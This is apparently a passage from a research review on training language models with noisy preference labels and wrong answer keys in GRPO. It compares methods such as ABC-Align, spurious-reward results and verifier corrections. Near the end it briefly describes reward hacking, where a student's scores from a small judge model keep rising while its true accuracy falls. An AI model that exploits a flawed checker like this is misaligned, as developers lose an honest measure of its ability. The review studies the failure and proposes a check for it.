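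One weakness of the formula is that $n$ counts the true labels in a single training step, not in the whole dataset. The reward-model experiments used 16 per step and the DPO experiments used 8. With the example's values, 16 true labels give $a^*=0.14$, so training relies mostly on synthetic labels even if the developer has thousands of true ones. Random noise partly cancels over many steps, but bias pushes the student in the same direction every time, so the best weight for one step may be too low for a whole run. Frankel and colleagues' convergence proof allows for a lasting error of this kind. In an appendix, they propose a variant that keeps a running estimate of the bias and subtracts it.

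### Results with randomly flipped labels

In the main experiments, Frankel and colleagues kept the original labels on a small share of the pairs and created synthetic labels for the rest by randomly flipping some of the originals. They trained the reward models on the Skywork preference data, updating only the final scoring layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For DPO, they trained all of Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback. The table gives accuracy at picking the better response. The RewardBench column shows results for a reward model trained on Skywork and tested on a different set of pairs.

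| Method | Reward model, 1% true labels, 20% flips | RewardBench, 5% true labels, 10% flips | DPO, 5% true labels, 10% flips | DPO, 30% true labels, 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels only | 64% | 61.1% | 64% | 68% |
| All labels pooled | – | 64.8% | 67% | 70% |
| PP-SSL | 70% | 67.0% | 69% | 72% |
| ABC-Align | 77% | 69.2% | 72% | 75% |

The GRPO experiment used grade-school maths problems. Answers to a small share of the problems were rewarded for being correct, and a less reliable reward model scored the rest. The student trained with ABC-Align solved 72.1% of new problems when 5% of the training problems had correctness rewards, and 75.2% when 30% did. The student trained with PP-SSL scored 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower.

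Random label flips favour a method that tolerates bias, because the resulting bias shrinks preferences but hardly affects ranking accuracy. The reward-model and DPO experiments measured ranking accuracy and did not test the text that the DPO students wrote, where shrunken preferences do more harm.

The pooled baseline also looks weak. In the DPO experiment with 5% true labels, pooling combines about 2,900 true labels with 55,000 that are 90% accurate. By the $(1-2\eta)^2$ rule, together they are equivalent to about 38,000 correct labels. Yet the student trained on them scored slightly lower than one trained on only 17,400 true labels (30% of the total). Better training settings for the baseline might have narrowed ABC-Align's lead.

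Another result does not fit the main comparison. When Frankel and colleagues tested fixed weights on the reward-modelling task, ABC-Align with its automatic weights was about 68% accurate with 5% true labels and 10% flips. In the main comparison, ABC-Align reached 77% even though it had fewer true labels and twice as many flips. The methods ranked in the same order in both experiments, so their order is more trustworthy than the size of the gaps between them.

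### Results with real labellers

Frankel and colleagues also replaced the random flips with labels from four reward models, whose mistakes depended on features such as length and formatting. True labels made up 5% of the data, and a reward model trained on those alone scored 66%.

| Labeller | Agreement with true labels | All labels pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
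| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2 Large | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align did best with every labeller in this harder, more realistic test. Pooling true and synthetic labels was worse than using the true labels alone once agreement fell to 66%, so a developer with a labeller of that quality should not simply mix its labels in.

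The most accurate labeller did not produce the best result under ABC-Align. The student may again have been unable to reproduce some of a labeller's errors. But the gap is only 2 points, and with about 2,000 test pairs, each score has a margin of error of nearly 2 points, before counting variation between training runs. The other two methods did better with the more accurate labeller.

The last row is harder to explain, because adding labels from an untrained scoring layer raised accuracy from 66% to 71%, even though that layer agreed with the true labels only half the time. According to the paper's theory, a method can do no better than ignore an uninformative labeller, as PP-SSL seems to have done. The choice of test pairs alone can't explain so large a difference, although Frankel and colleagues report no repeated runs for this table. DeDPO similarly improved one image model using labels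 that were no better than guesses.

The labels may have helped by reducing overfitting rather than by adding information about preferences. The scoring layer has about 3,000 adjustable weights and there were only about 3,900 true labels, so a model trained on the true labels alone could easily overfit. Mixing in any second source of gradients weakens each true label's influence on the weights, which may limit this. To test the explanation, a researcher could add ordinary regularisation to the model trained on true labels alone. If that also raised its accuracy to about 71%, part of ABC-Align's advantage with the better labellers would probably come from reduced overfitting too.

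## Wrong answer keys in reinforcement learning

Maths and coding problems test the effect of wrong feedback more cleanly than preference pairs do, because a program can check whether an answer is correct. Researchers corrupt some of the answers used in training, then grade the student model against correct ones. One study reported large gains with every answer wrong, while another found harm with only 10% wrong. These results conflict less than they seem to, because several students lost only a few points with up to 30% of answers wrong, and the gains from entirely wrong answers came largely from habits the student already had. The damage depends mainly on how often the student's own answer matches the wrong one in the key.

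### How GRPO uses an answer key

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the student writes a group of $G$ responses to each problem, and a program compares their final answers with the key. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. GRPO converts the rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$ into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

GRPO makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also clips its updates, so the loss typically stops pushing up a rewarded token's probability once it has risen by 20% since the student wrote the responses. A similar limit applies to decreases.

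Suppose the correct answer is 12, and the student writes 12 in five of eight responses, 15 in two and 20 in one. The table shows the advantages under three answer keys.

| Answer key | Responses with 12 | Responses with 15 | Response with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (correct) | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| 15 (wrong) | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 99 (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong answer key active if the student can produce that answer and inactive if it cannot. If the student sometimes answers 15, a wrong key of 15 is active and trains it towards that mistake. A wrong key of 99 is inactive if the student never answers 99, and it has no effect because every response earns the same reward.

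With GRPO, a wrong answer key reinforces an error only when the student produces that error. If the student gives a particular wrong answer 1% of the time, a group of eight responses contains it only about 8% of the time. *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (2026), a study of speech recognition, describes this protection as "self-limiting rather than self-correcting", since training still reinforces the error whenever the student produces it. DPO lacks this protection because a mislabelled preference pair already contains both responses, so training pushes the student towards the worse one whether or not the student would ever have written it.

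Errors can also come from the checker. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, analyse a checker that reverses all its verdicts on a group with probability $p$. A reversal turns every advantage $A_i$ into $-A_i$, so the average advantage is

$$(1-p)A_i - pA_i = (1-2p)A_i$$

Random flips shrink the lead of the better response in a preference pair by the same factor.

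### Large gains from wrong answers

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward. To make a wrong answer key, they sampled the model's answers to each problem, took the most common one, and kept the problems where it seemed to be wrong. They then rewarded the model for matching those answers. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

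| Reward given for | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 points |
| Matching the model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| Matching a wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Nothing (random rewards) | 21.4 points |
| Putting an answer in a box | 13.8 points |

Random rewards carry no information about maths, so the gain from training on them must have come from something the model could already do. Before training, 65% of its solutions included Python code, which it could not run. It got 61% of problems right when it wrote code and 28% when it did not. Training with any of the weak or wrong rewards raised the share of solutions with code to about 90% or more. Starting each response with a sentence about using Python raised accuracy by 15 points without any training.

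Clipping explains how random rewards could favour what a model already tends to write. A token with a probability of 90% can never reach the upper limit, which would be 108%, while a token with a probability of 1% stops at 1.2%. The effect of this asymmetry builds up over many random updates. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer produced a reliable improvement. *Spurious Rewards* states in its revised abstract that gains from random rewards need not reflect real improvements in capability.

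Wrong answer keys contain more information than random rewards. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the correct ones, so the student was rewarded for mostly sound reasoning. To match any key, the student also had to finish its solution and state an answer clearly.

Llama and OLMo models gained little from wrong or random rewards, and some got worse. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the benefit depended on the test. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, wrong answer keys added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct ones. On AIME 2025, which appeared after the model's training data was collected, no reward except correct answers added more than 4.5 points. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes such unreliable results to test problems in the model's training data. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least outperform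 better prompting before anyone credits it with improving reasoning.

### After removing the correct answers

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of the supposedly wrong keys and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and the original checker had missed correct answers written in a different form. They had GPT-5 Pro list all the valid answers to each problem and another model compare the keys with those lists. This removed 16.4% of the keys and left 12,769 problems.

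The removed keys covered about 2,500 problems, enough for a student to learn a lot from. The cleaned set may still contain a few correct keys, since 16.4% is well below 8 in 20. However, a final check of 100 of the model's comparisons found no mistakes.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when trained on the cleaned wrong keys than when trained on correct ones. On the AIME and AMC competition sets, it scored 10.0 and 8.5 points lower. A format reward, given for any boxed answer, worked at least as well as the wrong keys. In the original experiment, wrong answers had beaten the format reward by 10 points, so the new result undercuts the idea that they teach useful reasoning.

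Training with the wrong keys still raised the share of problems the student solved on its first attempt. But when Zhu and Kang counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts was right, the student scored up to 6.1 points lower than before training. It had become more consistent but had lost some of its less common correct solutions. It also received more than twice as much reward during training as the student with correct keys, because the wrong keys matched answers it already tended to give.

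Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answer keys rose. It was 1.5 points lower with 10% of keys wrong and 9.8 points lower with all of them wrong. On tests this small, a 1.5-point difference alone could be chance, but the steady decline makes a real loss likely.

Keys chosen at random, such as an integer between 1 and 1,000, did the most harm, leaving the student 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy. Most of these keys should have had no effect, because no response would match them. The harm may occur because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives rare matches a large weight. If one response in a group of 16 matches the key, its advantage is 3.9, so the few updates that occur strongly reinforce lucky guesses.

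Zhu and Kang also studied errors that people had made. They took 600 training examples from BIRD, a collection of questions paired with SQL database queries, and found that 62% of the reference queries were wrong. They corrected these by hand and trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on both the original and corrected sets. The models trained on the original set scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower on a corrected test set. The lower scores could have come from learning wrong queries, from having fewer usable examples (228 instead of 600), or both. Training on those 228 alone would separate the two causes.

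### Students that tolerated 30% wrong feedback

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion with active wrong keys in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They chose problems, usually 2,048, that a student solved in at least one but not all of 16 attempts, and replaced some of the keys with the student's most common wrong answer.

Most students performed about as well with up to 30% of the answer keys wrong as they did with correct keys. Qwen models kept improving in maths and science when 70% of the keys were wrong. Llama models did worse once half the keys were wrong, and so did a Qwen model trained on graph puzzles, which are probably rare in its earlier training data.

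Qwen's earlier training is a better explanation for its tolerance here than clipping. Clipping cannot be the cause because the researchers made only one update per batch of responses, so no probability had moved from its starting value when they applied the clipping limit. On maths problems, Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast whatever share of the keys was wrong, which suggests that Llama was memorising answers. A judge model also found that Llama's reasoning often failed to support its final answer, even when the answer was correct.

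Rahman and colleagues tested this explanation by changing how a Llama model was trained before reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter base model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then had it imitate worked solutions with full reasoning. During reinforcement learning, this model improved even with 70% of the answer keys wrong, while Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same model did not. Imitating full reasoning without the extra mathematical text was not enough. Whether a model can improve despite wrong keys therefore depends partly on what it has already learned.

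Plesner and colleagues tested the effect of random checker errors by training Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests. The model passed 49% of tests before training and 89% afterwards. Reversing all the results for a randomly chosen 20% of groups lowered the final pass rate by less than 1 point, and reversing 30% lowered it by 2 points. At 40%, the pass rate dropped substantially. These estimates are rough. At 20%, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

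These errors did less harm than permanently wrong keys because the researchers redrew them each time the student attempted a problem. A problem that got reversed feedback once would usually get correct feedback the next time. Errors also lowered the score less when they reversed whole groups together. With 10% of results flipped, the final score was 88.3% when whole groups were reversed and 85.2% when each test result was flipped separately, compared with 88.4% for correct feedback. Separate flips can change which response in a group looks best even when most of the results are right. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

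### Comparing active and inactive wrong keys

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 maths problems with both kinds of wrong key. The inactive keys were strings the model was very unlikely to write. The active keys were wrong answers the model had just given, and were updated during training. The table shows average scores on six maths tests. The model averaged 24.8 before training. The last two columns show results with a correction method they call online label refinement.

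| Keys wrong | Inactive | Active | Inactive, refined | Active, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 44.9 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 44.4 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 44.9 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 38.9 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 37.4 | 25.1 |

When 90% of keys were wrong, active keys were clearly worse and left the student below its starting score. At intermediate error rates, the two kinds of key did surprisingly similar damage to maths scores, but the gap was wider on three tests of science and general knowledge. With 70% of keys wrong, students averaged 54.7 on those tests with inactive keys and 46.7 with active ones.

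The scores are irregular, and chance seems to have moved them by several points. For example, refinement gave a better result with 50% active wrong keys than with 30%. The 6-point gap between active and inactive keys at 10% may also be exaggerated, because it comes from only 80 problems.

A student can improve despite active wrong keys because problems share methods. Learning to solve correctly labelled problems also makes the right answer more likely on mislabelled ones. In Yang and colleagues' theory, the right answer gains ground on a mislabelled problem as long as

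$$\gamma\,(1-\rho)\,G_c > \rho\,G_n$$

where $\rho$ is the share of wrong keys, $G_c$ and $G_n$ are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and wrongly labelled problems, and $\gamma$ measures how much learning carries over between problems. The theory also assumes that the student starts out more likely to give the right answer than the wrong one in the key. When half of the keys were wrong, the student's most common answer became more accurate at a similar rate on both kinds of problem early in training, then improved more slowly on the mislabelled ones.

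Online label refinement uses this early progress to replace keys:

1. Train normally for several passes through the data, recording the student's most common answer to each problem and how often it gave that answer.
2. Check whether that answer is becoming more common, and whether it has also been the most common answer over training so far.
3. If both are true, use it as the new key. Otherwise, keep the original.

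With 50% active wrong keys, more than 90% of the replacements were correct. Dropping either condition lowered their accuracy by about 20 points. However, a student may become steadily more confident in a mistake, and refinement helped much less when 90% of keys were wrong. *DE-Venus* (2026), which builds the method into a larger training system, also reports gains at every noise level. Its largest maths gain is the same 8.8 points as in the original study, so its results may come from the same runs rather than an independent replication.

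Some remedies for noisy labels work badly with GRPO. With 50% active wrong keys, keeping only the problems with the smallest loss reduced the maths average from 35.5 to 18.1. A small loss often means only that all the responses earned the same reward, not that the key is right.

### Correcting for a faulty checker

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, distinguish two error rates. The false positive rate $\rho_0$ is the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer, and the false negative rate $\rho_1$ is the chance that it rejects a correct one. If $\tilde r$ is the checker's verdict, their backward correction replaces it with

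$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r-\rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}$$

If a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers ($\rho_0=0.1$) and rejects 20% of correct ones ($\rho_1=0.2$), the corrected reward is 1.29 for an accepted answer and −0.14 for a rejected one. Correct answers then average $0.8\times1.29-0.2\times0.14=1$, and wrong ones average 0. Robust DPO corrects preference labels in the same way. GRPO's normalisation, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, would undo any such rescaling, so the corrected values are fed directly into the update without it.

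Their forward correction needs only the false negative rate, $\rho_1$. It gives accepted answers a weight of $\rho_1$ (0.2 in the example) and rejected ones a weight of $\rho_1-1$ (−0.8). These weights average zero for correct answers and −0.7 for wrong ones, so training works by discouraging wrong answers. It also avoids dividing by a number that may be close to zero, and it was less sensitive to errors in the estimated rate.

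The experiments also covered real checker errors. A rule-based program checked the students' answers, and in some runs a small language model reviewed a sample of the rejections to estimate $\rho_1$. The table shows average scores on six maths tests.

| Student | Before training | Rules | Model judge | Rules with reviews | Reviews and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
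| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction added about 2 points to the results from rules alone. Part of this gain may come from dropping GRPO's normalisation. Simply accepting the reviewer's verdicts lowered the score for three of the four students, perhaps because the reviewer also approved some wrong answers.

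Zhu and Kang tested the same forward correction with 50% of keys wrong and found no consistent benefit, even though they supplied the true error rates. Four other GRPO variants also failed to help, and all five methods scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on correct keys. The correction assumes that every problem is equally likely to be affected by errors. But a wrong key causes every correct answer to its problem to be marked wrong and has no effect on other problems, so a single average error rate doesn't accurately describe either the problems with wrong keys or those with correct keys.

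### How far the results conflict

The table compares accuracy losses relative to correct feedback. Rahman and colleagues presented their results mainly as curves, so they are not included.

| Study | Wrong feedback | Student | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | 30% of groups reversed, redrawn each time | Qwen3 8B | 2.0 |
| Zhu and Kang | 10% of keys | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.5 |
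| Zhu and Kang | All keys | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8.5–10.0 |
| Shao and colleagues | All keys, though at least 16% were correct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 5.0 |
| Zhu and Kang | 62% of SQL queries, human errors | Five larger models | 5.7–12.1 |
| Yang and colleagues | 30% of keys, active | Qwen3-4B-Base | about 7.5 |

The baseline for the last figure is the student with 10% inactive wrong keys, so the loss relative to fully correct keys could differ somewhat.

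In the dispute over entirely wrong answer keys, the two reported losses on MATH-500 are 5 and 9 points, compared with training on correct keys. Correct keys left in the data by mistake probably explain much of the difference between these results, and both experiments used a model that improves even with random rewards. "Destructive" is a fair description of the 9-point loss, but if correct keys add about 29 points, training on wrong keys still provides about two thirds of that gain.

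The results differ more at 30%, where Rahman and colleagues found little loss with active wrong keys and Yang and colleagues found a large one. Yang and colleagues' experiment was harsher because it kept updating the wrong keys to match mistakes the student was still making. A fixed wrong key does less harm once the student stops giving that answer. Their experiment also used fewer problems and did not limit them to ones the student could sometimes solve. Nobody has yet tested both kinds of active key on the same model and problems.

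### What carries over to preference labels

A student's ability to learn with 70% of answer keys wrong does not show that it could learn with 70% of preference labels wrong. Wrong keys to different problems have little in common, so the correct keys can still provide the strongest shared signal. When most preference labels are reversed, the shared signal favours the worse responses. Preference errors are also always active in DPO, whereas wrong answer keys can be inactive. Flip-rate curves for preference pairs are therefore a better guide to preference training than results for inactive keys.

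The results suggest a useful control for preference experiments. A researcher could train one student on randomly assigned labels and another on labels that reward only formatting, then repeat the comparison with a second model family. If those students improve nearly as much as one trained on the real labels, the improvement is weak evidence of label quality.

Reinforcement learning with wrong answer keys is most like training on wrong preference labels when a model judges the student's new answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that GRPO reinforces whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct became worse when trained on the verdicts of a small judge model, but improved when trained with rules that sometimes rejected correct answers.

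Plesner and colleagues saw a similar failure when they asked models to predict whether code would pass its tests. A student trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached 87% accuracy, close to the 90% peak of a student trained with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the student peaked at 70% and then fell to 65%, even as the scores it received from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one also accepted more wrong ones. A developer could catch this failure during training by running the real tests on a small sample of the answers that the judge accepts.
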